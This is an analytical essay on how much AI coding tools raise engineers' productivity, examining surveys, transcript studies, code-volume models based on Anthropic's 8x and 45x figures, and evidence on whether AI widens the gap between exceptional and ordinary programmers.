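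Anthropic's employees report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. If they followed that wording, the fourfold estimate applies to their old tasks, and the gain in value should be at least as high. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about their new tasks instead. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic survey of model use for its sample size and framing, and said that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

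### Seven people's transcripts

Records of what people did with AI avoid some of these problems. For another study, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if several agents were running.

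Dividing the first number by the second gave time savings between 1.5-fold and 13-fold, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once, and the others had little more than one. METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound on each person's uplift, for several reasons:

- The transcripts cover only the tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code. Someone who becomes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gains a factor of 2.5 overall, on METR's reckoning.
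- The language model usually gave longer estimates than people did when METR compared the two on 34 samples.
- The seven staff know their own field and would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer.
- Some of the work was Cadillac tasks.

METR reports that, of eight pull requests one person examined, three and a half were work that would not have happened without AI. They made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which employees said that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

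Cadillac tasks of that size can't account for a large speed-up by themselves. If a person works ten times as fast and the extra tasks are worth nothing, removing those tasks leaves a factor of 7.3 if they make up 27 percent of the work, and 5.3 if they make up 47 percent. Explaining the drop from 10 to the survey's 2 would also require the other three reasons, or a fourth that is harder to see. The fourth is that people may do their old tasks more elaborately than they would have by hand, with more tests and charts than anyone needs.

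### What eight times as much code implies

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's guess about what would have happened without AI, but estimating output from them requires a model of how the two are related. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how large the true gain could be.

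Kwa supposed that before AI, researchers at Anthropic spent half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. He assumed that AI speeds up only the code, and that researchers then divide their time in the best way. If g is the speed-up in coding, σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and β the share of time that coding took before AI, total output grows by a factor of

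U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code grows by a factor of

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 from Anthropic's count, the two equations give the speed-up and the output for any elasticity σ. When σ is 1, people keep spending half their time on code, and output is M^β, the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
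|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Total output is almost the same in every row because two effects cancel. If extra code is of little use without other work to match, researchers will spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the hours they saved went into the other work. If extra code can replace other work, they will code for most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same count. A count of code therefore gives a narrower estimate of total output than a measured speed-up does. Given only that coding had become eight times as fast, the formula would give anything from 2.2 to 4.5 times the output over the same range of elasticities.

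The cancellation is so neat partly by chance. Kwa shows that it is most exact when code has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure was 8.

The model also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024, which is its weak point. Kwa considered three ways this could be wrong. One is that AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing 8 by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and about 2.1 times the output.

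Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models didn't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. He concedes that verbosity could get worse as output rises, because people who no longer have time to read the code won't notice the bloat.

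Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rework of a project's entire statistical method for one check. People wouldn't spend even a few minutes on such code if it were worthless. Since agents speed up most people at METR by less than a factor of 25 on it, he reckons it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the code they would write by hand. The third possibility is that people write more code than is good for their research because working with agents is fun.

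When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. He settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone and thought a figure below 2 was unlikely. His colleague Nate Rush disagreed. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of the rest has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula then gives 1.6 times the output. Anthropic has not published anything that settles the disagreement.

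The average could also have risen because the people in it changed, for example if occasional contributors stopped writing code. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Forty-five times as much code

A much larger number appeared four months later, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to an amended version quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the three months to 30 September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

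The two figures may not be comparable, although both are daily amounts per engineer and use 2024 as the baseline. The June figure counted lines that engineers merged, while the prospectus uses the word "contribution" without defining it, as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, for the news site Infobae. A contribution could be a line, a change or a set of changes. The jump from 8 to 45 is also out of line with earlier growth. It is a 5.6-fold increase in one quarter, after increases of 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold in the two previous quarters.

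A change of definition could produce a jump of about that size. In an earlier dispute over how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50 percent of merged lines, but closer to 90 percent of all code of any use, including single-use scripts. If people write as much code themselves as before, a 50 percent share means the total has doubled, and a 90 percent share means it has grown tenfold.

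The prospectus also gives Claude's share of the contributions in September, more than 90 percent, which allows a partial check. If engineers still typed as much as in 2024 and the total was 45 times as large, Claude's share would be 44/45, or nearly 98 percent. If its share was only a little over 90 percent, the remainder would be about four times what an engineer wrote in 2024, and nobody types that much more than before. Anthropic said in June that the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that other programs generate automatically, so part of the increase may have little to do with engineers.

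The next table nevertheless treats the 45 as a measure of the same thing as the 8. Kwa has not published an estimate for M = 45, so the table is a new calculation that uses his formulas and keeps his assumption that half of the time was spent coding.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 times | 4% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 times |
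| 2 | 23 times | 96% | 12.2 times |

The estimate is no longer robust. Changing the elasticity moved estimated output by only 6 percent between the lowest and highest values when there was eight times as much code, but by more than threefold when there was 45 times as much. Any single productivity gain based on the 45-fold increase therefore depends on the elasticity chosen.

Kwa ruled out very low elasticities by asking whether the implied speed-up and share of time were believable, and the same test is harder to pass here. A 550-fold speed-up would turn a year's coding into less than half a day, including the time spent giving instructions and looking at the result. At the other extreme, engineers would do almost nothing but produce code, even though Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention has become the bottleneck at the company. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity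 of 0.25 between code and human effort for developers on GitHub. That is not quite the same quantity, but if it applied here, coding would have to be more than 250,000 times as fast. An elasticity near 1 is the easiest to believe, unless many of the new lines are worth much less than the old ones.

Allowing for that lowers the results and brings them closer together. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be and half of the remainder is worthless, 45 times as many lines amount to about 12 times as much useful code. Output is then 3.1, 3.5 or 4.0 times as large, depending on which of the three elasticities is used. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code".

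METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a rough outside check on these numbers. METR's researchers saw internal evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, although the company redacted most of what they had found informative. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

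Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Doubling progress would then take about 3.5 times the output per researcher. That is close to 3.7, the lowest output in the table, and to the middle of the range after the discounts for long and worthless code. Output 12.2 times as high would have made progress about four times as fast. The rule is crude, and a company can write a lot of code unrelated to improving its models, but the comparison favours the lower estimates.

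### When no amount of time would have been enough

Time-based measures can also understate the value of AI tools. METR notes in its survey that they may miss cases where AI makes more valuable tasks possible. An exceptional engineer might benefit mainly in this way.

Suppose an engineer's ordinary work is worth one unit an hour, so an eight-hour day is worth 8, and AI doesn't speed up any of it. With AI, though, she can spend one of those hours on a design worth 40 units that she could never have produced alone. Her day is now worth 47, almost six times as much. Her uplift on old tasks is 1, because none of them has become faster, and her uplift on new tasks is infinite, because she could never have finished the design without AI. METR's inequality still holds, but it only places the uplift in value between 1 and infinity.

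A timed experiment would also miss the gain. In a trial like METR's, she would probably not list the design as a task, since she might have to attempt it without AI. If she did list it and was assigned to work without AI, she would not finish, so there would be no time to record. In a survey about speed, she could give an enormous number or leave the design out, and neither answer would show what it was worth. Someone has to value the result directly, for instance by what customers pay for it or how much work it saves other people.

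Small gains in speed can also be very valuable when it matters who finishes first. If AI lets a company release a product after eight months instead of ten, the work has gone 1.25 times as fast. If a rival would have released a similar product after nine months, that gain could decide who gets most of the market. This breaks the third condition of METR's proof, that twice as much work is worth twice as much. The benefit is private, however, because customers would have had nearly the same product from the rival a month later.

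METR's question about copies allows for work that was impossible before, because a respondent could answer that no number of copies would be enough. But that answer would not show that no group of ordinary engineers could do the work. Copies of one engineer all lack the same knowledge, so a thousand of them might fail at something a single specialist would find routine. Karpathy's "expansion" into code he had lacked the skill to work on is an example. A better question would ask how many ordinary engineers with the same AI it would take to replace the person, and would allow the answer "no number". METR recommends putting such questions to managers, who would also have to do the hiring, instead of to the engineers being assessed.

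## Checking who gains most

Once everyone has AI, the number of ordinary engineers needed to replace an exceptional one depends on whose output AI multiplies most. The claim that AI widens the gap can mean two things, and one can be true without the other. For example, suppose one engineer produces 1 unit of work a week and another produces 3.

| Effect of AI | Weaker engineer | Stronger engineer | Difference | Ratio |
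|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both gain 2 units | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Both triple | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Weaker triples, stronger doubles | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Weaker doubles, stronger quadruples | 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

In the widening gap reading, the gap is the ratio of the stronger engineer's output to the weaker one's, so it widens only if AI multiplies the stronger engineer's output by more. The difference in output can grow even as the ratio falls, for example when the weaker engineer's output triples and the stronger one's doubles.

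### The early pattern

In the first studies of AI at work, the least experienced people usually gained most. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) summarises the best known of these, a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers got most of the gain, and the work of the most experienced sometimes got worse. The assistant also helped more with rare problems, which even good workers have had little practice solving.

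Programmers seemed to follow the same pattern. Among the freelancers who wrote a web server for Peng and colleagues, AI saved about 8 minutes less for each extra year of professional experience. But only 70 people finished the task, and a pattern this strong would appear about 6 percent of the time if experience made no difference. AI saved more time for those who programmed more hours a day, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it mainly helps people who lack practice.

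Measuring the saving in minutes also makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a beginner needs 200 minutes for a task and an expert needs 100, and AI halves both times. The beginner saves 100 minutes and the expert only 50, but the expert is still twice as fast. Peng and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with AI speeding everyone up by the same proportion.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) uses percentages, which avoid this problem. Of the three companies in its field experiments, only Microsoft supplied details about its developers. The table shows how much a coding assistant increased the number of pull requests in the lower and upper half of each division. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the assistant helped both halves equally.

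| How the developers were divided | Lower half | Upper half | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

The lower half gained more in all three comparisons, but chance could easily explain any of the differences. The split by earlier pull requests comes closest to testing whether the gap widens, and it shows the smallest difference. If each engineer in the lower half had produced 1 unit and each in the upper half 3, gains of 33 and 24 percent would reduce the ratio from 3 to 2.8.

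Cui and colleagues report in an appendix to the published version that offering the assistant had a significantly larger effect on junior, recently hired and less productive developers. They caution that this effect depends on both how many developers used the assistant and how much it helped those who did. Suppose the assistant makes every user 20 percent more productive, and 80 percent of juniors use it but only 40 percent of seniors do. Offering it then raises juniors' average output by 16 percent and seniors' by 8 percent.

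### Signs that experience helps

Later studies suggest the opposite, including one on coding agents. Suproteem Sarkar (2025), an economist at the University of Chicago, studied companies that used the code editor Cursor, and RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. After Cursor made its agent the default for generating code, the number of code changes merged each week rose by 39 percent at 24 organisations that had the product, compared with 8 that did not. Developers did not reverse significantly more of their changes over the next six months.

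Sarkar also found that experienced workers accepted more of the agent's code. An extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6 percent higher acceptance rate, even among people with similar roles and seniority. With the older autocomplete feature, less experienced workers had accepted more. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, experienced workers also asked the agent more often to explain code or make a plan before it wrote anything.

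These habits may well produce better results, but an acceptance rate doesn't measure output. An experienced engineer may accept more because she gives clearer instructions, because she recognises good code sooner, or because she has stopped checking so carefully. The 39 percent is an average for whole organisations, so it can't show whose output rose most.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured output by level of experience. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code using functions that people had written, mostly before good AI tools existed, and AI-written versions of the same functions. They then applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits made by about 160,000 developers between 2019 and 2024. For the American developers, they compared each person's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code.

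A developer who went from no AI-written code to 29 percent, the American average at the end of 2024, made 3.6 percent more commits. The gain came entirely from senior developers, who made 6.2 percent more. They were also the ones who began combining software libraries in new ways, which suggests they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, even though the newest GitHub users had AI write 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

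This is the clearest evidence that AI tools widen the gap between programmers, but the effect is small. If a senior developer produces 3 units and a junior produces 1, a 6.2 percent gain for the senior and none for the junior raises the ratio from 3 to about 3.2. Finding a significant effect for seniors but not for juniors also doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since the estimate for juniors may be too imprecise. The data also end before coding agents became dependable.

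Experience also affects what people do with an agent's work. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had prepared on GitHub up to August 2025. They scored each developer by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral".

| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
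|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests per developer | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Accepted | 73% | 72% |
| Accepted ones that reached the project's main version | 86% | 78% |
| Accepted ones that the developer had modified | 28% | 24% |
| Merged without any automatic checks | 11% | 19% |

Core developers took more care, and a larger share of their agents' work reached the main version, about 63 percent compared with 56 percent for peripheral developers. But peripheral developers used agents so much more that they got more agent-written changes into the main version per person, about 3.4 compared with 2.3. Neither comparison shows who gained more, because Cynthia and colleagues did not measure what the same people would have done without agents. Core developers may also find it easier to get changes accepted because colleagues trust them.

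The largest sign that AI widens the gap between strong and weak performers comes from outside programming. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen half got advice from an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. In a later version of the paper, Otis and colleagues report no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. If a weak business earned 1 unit and a strong one 3, these changes would raise the ratio of their earnings from 3 to about 3.8.

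The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference seems to come from which advice they followed. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that AI was "deepening inequality" between the lowest and highest performers. An engineer choosing among an agent's proposals is in a similar position, especially when no test can show which is best. But running a restaurant is a different job from designing software, and the gap widened partly because weak businesses got worse.

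Cui and colleagues cite one more paper on this side, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, about scientists. MIT has since disowned it, and it supports nothing.

### Starting from a low level

The largest data set on coding agents shows the ratio narrowing. Demirer and colleagues divided GitHub developers into quarters by how many commits they had made before adopting an agent that works under supervision. The figures in the last column of the table are approximate because they are calculated by applying each quarter's average percentage gain to its average starting level.

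| Earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain | Commits a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 1.3 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 3.2 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 7.5 |
| Highest quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 33.5 |

Before using agents, the most active quarter of developers made about 52 times as many commits as the least active quarter. Afterwards they made about 26 times as many, but the difference grew from about 20 commits a week to 32. Whether agents can be said to have helped the busiest developers most or least therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in commits or as a percentage.

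Such comparisons can produce narrowing by chance. With or without AI, people tend to get busier after an unusually quiet few months and slow down after an unusually hectic few, a pattern called regression to the mean. Demirer and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting developers by each adopter's earlier activity averaged with that of the matched non-adopter.

A more serious difficulty is that commit counts measure activity rather than ability. Someone who makes one commit every two or three weeks may be a superb engineer who works mostly on private code that GitHub doesn't show. If an agent lets her finish a hobby project in two evenings, she appears in the data as an unproductive developer who tripled her output. This may be why Demirer and colleagues find larger gains for people with low output, while Daniotti and colleagues find larger gains for people with long experience.

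Demirer and colleagues found one hint that skilled users gain more. Six months after adopting Claude Code, people were making 199 percent more commits, compared with 43 percent more for users of GitHub's own supervised agent. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, where people type instructions instead of clicking on menus, so it may have attracted more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any agent. It may also have been the better tool, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

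Timed trials measure how long a task takes, which is closer to ability than a count of commits. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's second trial, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 6 percent on average and by 25 percent for the developer who gained most, making that developer about 1.33 times as fast. The estimated reduction was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying several, partly because it gave a larger difference.

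The figure for the top developer is uncertain because each person did only about 14 tasks on average, about half of them without AI. If each person's times vary as much from task to task as they did in Nichols's course data, seven tasks with AI and seven without measure a developer's speed-up only to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Among 57 developers who all gained the same amount, the luckiest would then typically seem to have gained about 1.5 times as much as the average. TFD's statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the average to allow for this, which lowers the top figure but can also hide a real outlier.

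Even a precise figure would show only that people gain different amounts, as the spread among METR's own staff does, not that better engineers gain more. The trial also missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most. TFD adjusts for them using deliberately generous assumptions, which raises the overall speed-up to 20 percent. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't support a tenfold gain.

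### Can the AI work by itself?

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs proposed an explanation for the conflicting results in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In their model, less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable ones. AI that can only assist people mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, because it answers questions they couldn't. AI that can work autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, because it handles the routine problems and leaves them the hard ones.

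As a simplified example, suppose each problem takes a day, and one engineer can solve the easiest 50 percent of problems, another the easiest 90 percent, and an AI the easiest 70 percent. If the AI only answers questions, the weaker engineer can now solve 70 percent of problems, while the stronger one learns nothing from it. The ratio between the shares they can solve falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

If copies of the same AI attempt problems by themselves, also at one a day each, they get stuck on 30 percent of them and ask the stronger engineer. Each question takes her a tenth of a day, so she can answer ten a day and supervise about 33 copies. Together they solve 30 problems a day. The copies would have solved about 23 without her, so she adds almost 7. The weaker engineer can't answer any of the questions the AI gets stuck on, so he does best by attempting his own problems with its help, which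 adds a little under 0.7. The stronger engineer now adds ten times as much as the weaker one, although what they know hasn't changed.

Her advantage lasts only as long as she knows things the AI doesn't. If the AI can solve 85 percent of problems, she can supervise 67 copies but adds only 3.3 problems a day, about four times as much as the weaker engineer. If the AI can solve 90 percent, she can't answer any of its questions, and the two engineers add almost the same amount. The model therefore gives a reason to expect the gap between them to widen when agents first become useful and to close if agents keep improving.

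If Ide and Talamàs are right, coding assistants should have narrowed the gap between less and more productive developers, and agents should have widened it. The data only partly fit this prediction. Cui and colleagues found that an assistant helped less productive developers more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sarkar found that inexperienced workers accepted more output from autocomplete, while experienced workers accepted more from an agent, which is the reversal the model predicts.

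Two results don't fit. Daniotti and colleagues found that senior developers gained more at a time when most people were still using assistants. Demirer and colleagues found that the advantage for less active developers was even larger with agents than with assistants. With an assistant, the least active quarter gained 85 percent and the most active 21 percent, so the ratio of the most active quarter's output to the least active quarter's fell by about a third. With supervised agents, it fell by about half. Agents that submit finished pull requests on their own, which are closest to the autonomous AI in the model, raised commits from their earlier level by 105 percent for the least active quarter and only 7 percent for the most active.

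None of this tests the model directly, because the model is about knowledge, and researchers have measured years of experience or numbers of commits instead. The agents in most of these data also needed frequent supervision. The model's prediction applies better to the agents of late 2026, but nobody has published a comparison by ability for those.

### A further factor of ten?

Some programmers argue that 10x engineers will gain most from AI because they are always looking for better ways to work. They expect such an engineer to learn to use AI sooner and more thoroughly than her colleagues, and so gain another factor of 10. The usual reply is that she already writes code so fast that other work limits her output. Her speed may also come from methods she has refined for a particular kind of problem, and an agent may not fit into them.

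The reply's arithmetic is right if AI speeds up only the coding. Suppose an ordinary engineer spends 60 percent of the week writing code and a 10x engineer spends 30 percent, because she writes it quickly and colleagues keep asking for her advice. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the ordinary engineer's whole job goes 2.2 times as fast and hers goes 1.4 times as fast. Her productivity advantage falls from 10 times to about 6 times.

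But her other work may shrink too. Daniotti and colleagues cite a study in which senior developers with access to AI spent less time on coordination and more on coding. If the 10x engineer can also halve the time she spends on everything except code, by handing work to agents instead of explaining it to colleagues, she does her job 2.6 times as fast. If the ordinary engineer's other work stays the same, the ratio rises to about 12. Reaching a ratio of 100 would take a tenfold gain for her if the ordinary engineer gained nothing, and a larger one if both improved.

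Company data limit how common such gains can be. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 990 finish one task a week and 10 finish ten, for a total of 1,090. If those 10 become ten times as productive and nobody else improves, the total rises to 1,990, an increase of 83 percent. Chen and Stratton's data on 718 companies rule out an average increase in finished tasks of more than 12 percent. If all other engineers still finish one task a week, no more than about one engineer in 740 can have gone from 10 tasks to 100.

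That limit rules out every company having a few such people, but some could still exist. Estimates of how much programmers differ imply that at most about one in 2,000 is consistently ten times as fast as the median. If all of them became ten times faster still, the total number of finished tasks would rise by only 4 or 5 percent. Counting tasks also misses any top engineer who uses AI to do one far more valuable task instead of a hundred ordinary ones.

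### How to find stars by mistake

Several companies that sell tools for measuring developers' work have compared heavy users of AI with other developers. According to LeadDev, GitClear studied more than 2,000 developers from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that "power users" of AI made the most commits, code changes and pull requests. DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?* (2025) covers 16,301 developers at large companies. Those who used AI every day merged the most pull requests, and recent hires who used it daily merged more than longer-serving colleagues who didn't use it.

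DX concludes that heavy use "drives real gains", but the heavy users may have been the most productive developers before they had AI. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and group developers by their earlier output.

Picking the top performers after the fact creates a widening gap even if AI doesn't help better engineers more than others. Suppose that ability, measured on a logarithmic scale, has a standard deviation of 0.47, the figure that Jørgensen's analysis implies for lasting differences between programmers. Suppose also that the gain from AI, on the same scale, has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent of ability. The best of 100 engineers then produces about 3.2 times as much as the median engineer before AI, and about 4 times as much with it.

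The engineer who comes first in the second ranking will typically have a gain about 1.5 times the median engineer's. That engineer comes first partly because they were already good and partly because they happened to gain a lot. On average, the best engineers in the old ranking gained no more than anyone else, so an interviewer who asked only the new leader would wrongly conclude that AI favours the best. The spread between engineers has still grown, which matters to an employer.

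Treating experience as talent is another common error. A recent graduate may be a more talented engineer than someone with twenty years' experience. Experience also brings knowledge of a particular company's code, which is useful for checking an agent's work but isn't what people mean by a 10x engineer. It is also a mistake to conclude that talent doesn't matter because beginners gain most. Lobentanzer counts METR's first trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI, as evidence that AI helps experts less. But METR recruited only experienced developers, so the trial can't show whether beginners would have done better on the same tasks.

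Short studies may also be misleading about beginners because they end before any effect on learning appears. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 percent on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5 percent for students who had studied without it. If junior engineers finish more tasks with AI but learn less from each one, the gap between them and senior engineers could narrow this year but widen over the next ten years.

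Measuring the wrong thing can also make an engineer look exceptional. Companies usually pay for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Token counts measure how much AI an engineer has used, not what she has produced. An engineer whose first agent solves a problem in ten minutes uses far fewer tokens than one who runs eight agents all night and throws the results away. Ranking engineers by lines of code is only slightly better, since those who check their work least can add the most code.

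### The people missing from the data

No published study looks separately at the extreme top of the distribution, and the argument about exceptional engineers can't be settled without that evidence. Cui and colleagues compared the upper half of Microsoft's developers with the lower half. Demirer and colleagues looked at the top quarter, and Cynthia and colleagues at the top fifth. If one developer in 2,000 is exceptional, she makes up 0.2 percent of the top quarter, so even a hundredfold gain for her would add only about 20 percentage points to that group's average.

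Demirer and colleagues might have detected an effect of that size in their large GitHub study, but they replaced the most extreme 1 percent of values with less extreme ones. They had measured each developer's output relative to that person's own past, so this reduced the largest gains, which are the ones a hundredfold engineer would show. Researchers have good reasons to do this. In the Microsoft data that Cui and colleagues used, the average developer completed 0.9 pull requests a week, but the highest count for one developer in a week was 892. That number is much more likely to have come from an automated script than from an exceptional engineer, but researchers can't distinguish the two from a count alone.

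In a 2025 version of their paper, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues wrote that future research should look at "the upper tail of elite programmers", where they expected the most important breakthroughs. Researchers would first have to identify exceptional engineers from the work they did before they had AI, preferably by asking their coworkers as well as counting output. They would then compare how much AI raised those engineers' output with how much it raised the output of ordinary engineers who had the same tools and training.

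The study would not need many people, but each would have to do many tasks. To measure one engineer's speed-up to within about 20 percent, researchers would need roughly 60 tasks, half of them done without AI, even if the tasks were as uniform as Nichols's exercises. Few exceptional engineers would agree to do thirty tasks without AI in late 2026, and an employer who could persuade them would lose much of their most valuable time.

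## Testing whether AI extends what one engineer can think of and build

The new-class claim depends most on work that an exceptional engineer could not have done at all without AI, and timed tasks can't measure that work. The claim is that AI lets her build things outside her own skills and conceive of things no group of ordinary engineers would. Researchers have tested versions of both parts, though seldom on exceptional engineers.

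### Building in unfamiliar languages

Most programmers work comfortably in only a few programming languages. A file's language is easy to identify, so the number of languages someone works in can serve as a rough measure of their range. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) counted the languages that Claude Code users worked in on GitHub. Xu works for GitHub, and Quispe was a research associate there in the summer of 2026.

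They begin with a model of when a developer takes on a project. She does so if the project's value is above a threshold, which is higher for languages she doesn't know. A coding assistant lowers the threshold by γs − r, where s is her skill in the language, γ is how much the assistant adds per unit of skill, and r is the cost of using it. If γ is 5 and r is 1, the assistant lowers the threshold by 3.5 in a language where her skill is 0.9. In one where her skill is 0.1, it would raise the threshold by 0.5, because she can't make much use of suggestions she can barely read. She does better without it in that language.

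An agent lets her hand over a share λ of the work. If we leave out the terms for risk, this lowers the threshold by

λ(az − h) − k

Here z is the agent's competence, a is her general ability to specify and check work, h is what she would produce in that language by herself, and k is the cost of running the agent and checking its output. Suppose the agent does 80 percent of the work, z is 5, h is 1 and k is 1.2. For a developer whose ability is 2, the threshold falls by 0.8 × (10 − 1) − 1.2 = 6. If it was 10 before, it is now 4, so projects valued between 4 and 10 become worth doing. For a developer whose ability is 1, the threshold falls by only 2.

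The model assumes that more able developers gain more from an agent in any one unfamiliar language. It also predicts that people who know few languages will add the most languages, simply because more are unfamiliar to them. It concerns what developers can deliver, not what they have learned. For example, someone who writes only Python may now release a program in Rust without being able to write Rust unaided.

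To test the model, Quispe and Xu estimated when each developer began using an agent from the line that Claude Code normally adds to commits, naming Claude as co-author. They found 7.8 million commits with this line and used the date of each developer's first one as the adoption date. They followed 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and identified the languages in 57 million changed files. Like Chen and Stratton in their study of companies, they compared early adopters with later ones. They left out 214 developers whose commits showed that they had used another agent first.

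| Increase in languages per developer | Month of adoption | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages worked in | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| The same, without the languages of the first Claude commit | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same, counting only commits that don't name Claude | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Languages not seen earlier in the developer's record | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

An increase of 2.5 languages a month looks large next to the average of 0.9 before adoption. Part of the increase is circular, because the commit that marks adoption is itself in some language, which is included in the count. The second and third rows address this, and most of the increase remains.

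The low starting figure is a more serious problem. It is below 1 because Quispe and Xu counted months without public work as zero. In months when the early adopters did any programming, they used 2.9 languages on average. In the month of adoption every developer was active, by definition, and the average was about 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4. That is only 0.5 more than in an ordinary active month, so about four-fifths of the increase could come from comparing a month when everyone was working with months when most people weren't. Claude may be the reason some of them were working. Quispe and Xu also tried false adoption dates twelve months early and found no effect. That counts against several other kinds of error but not this one, because developers didn't have to be active on the false dates.

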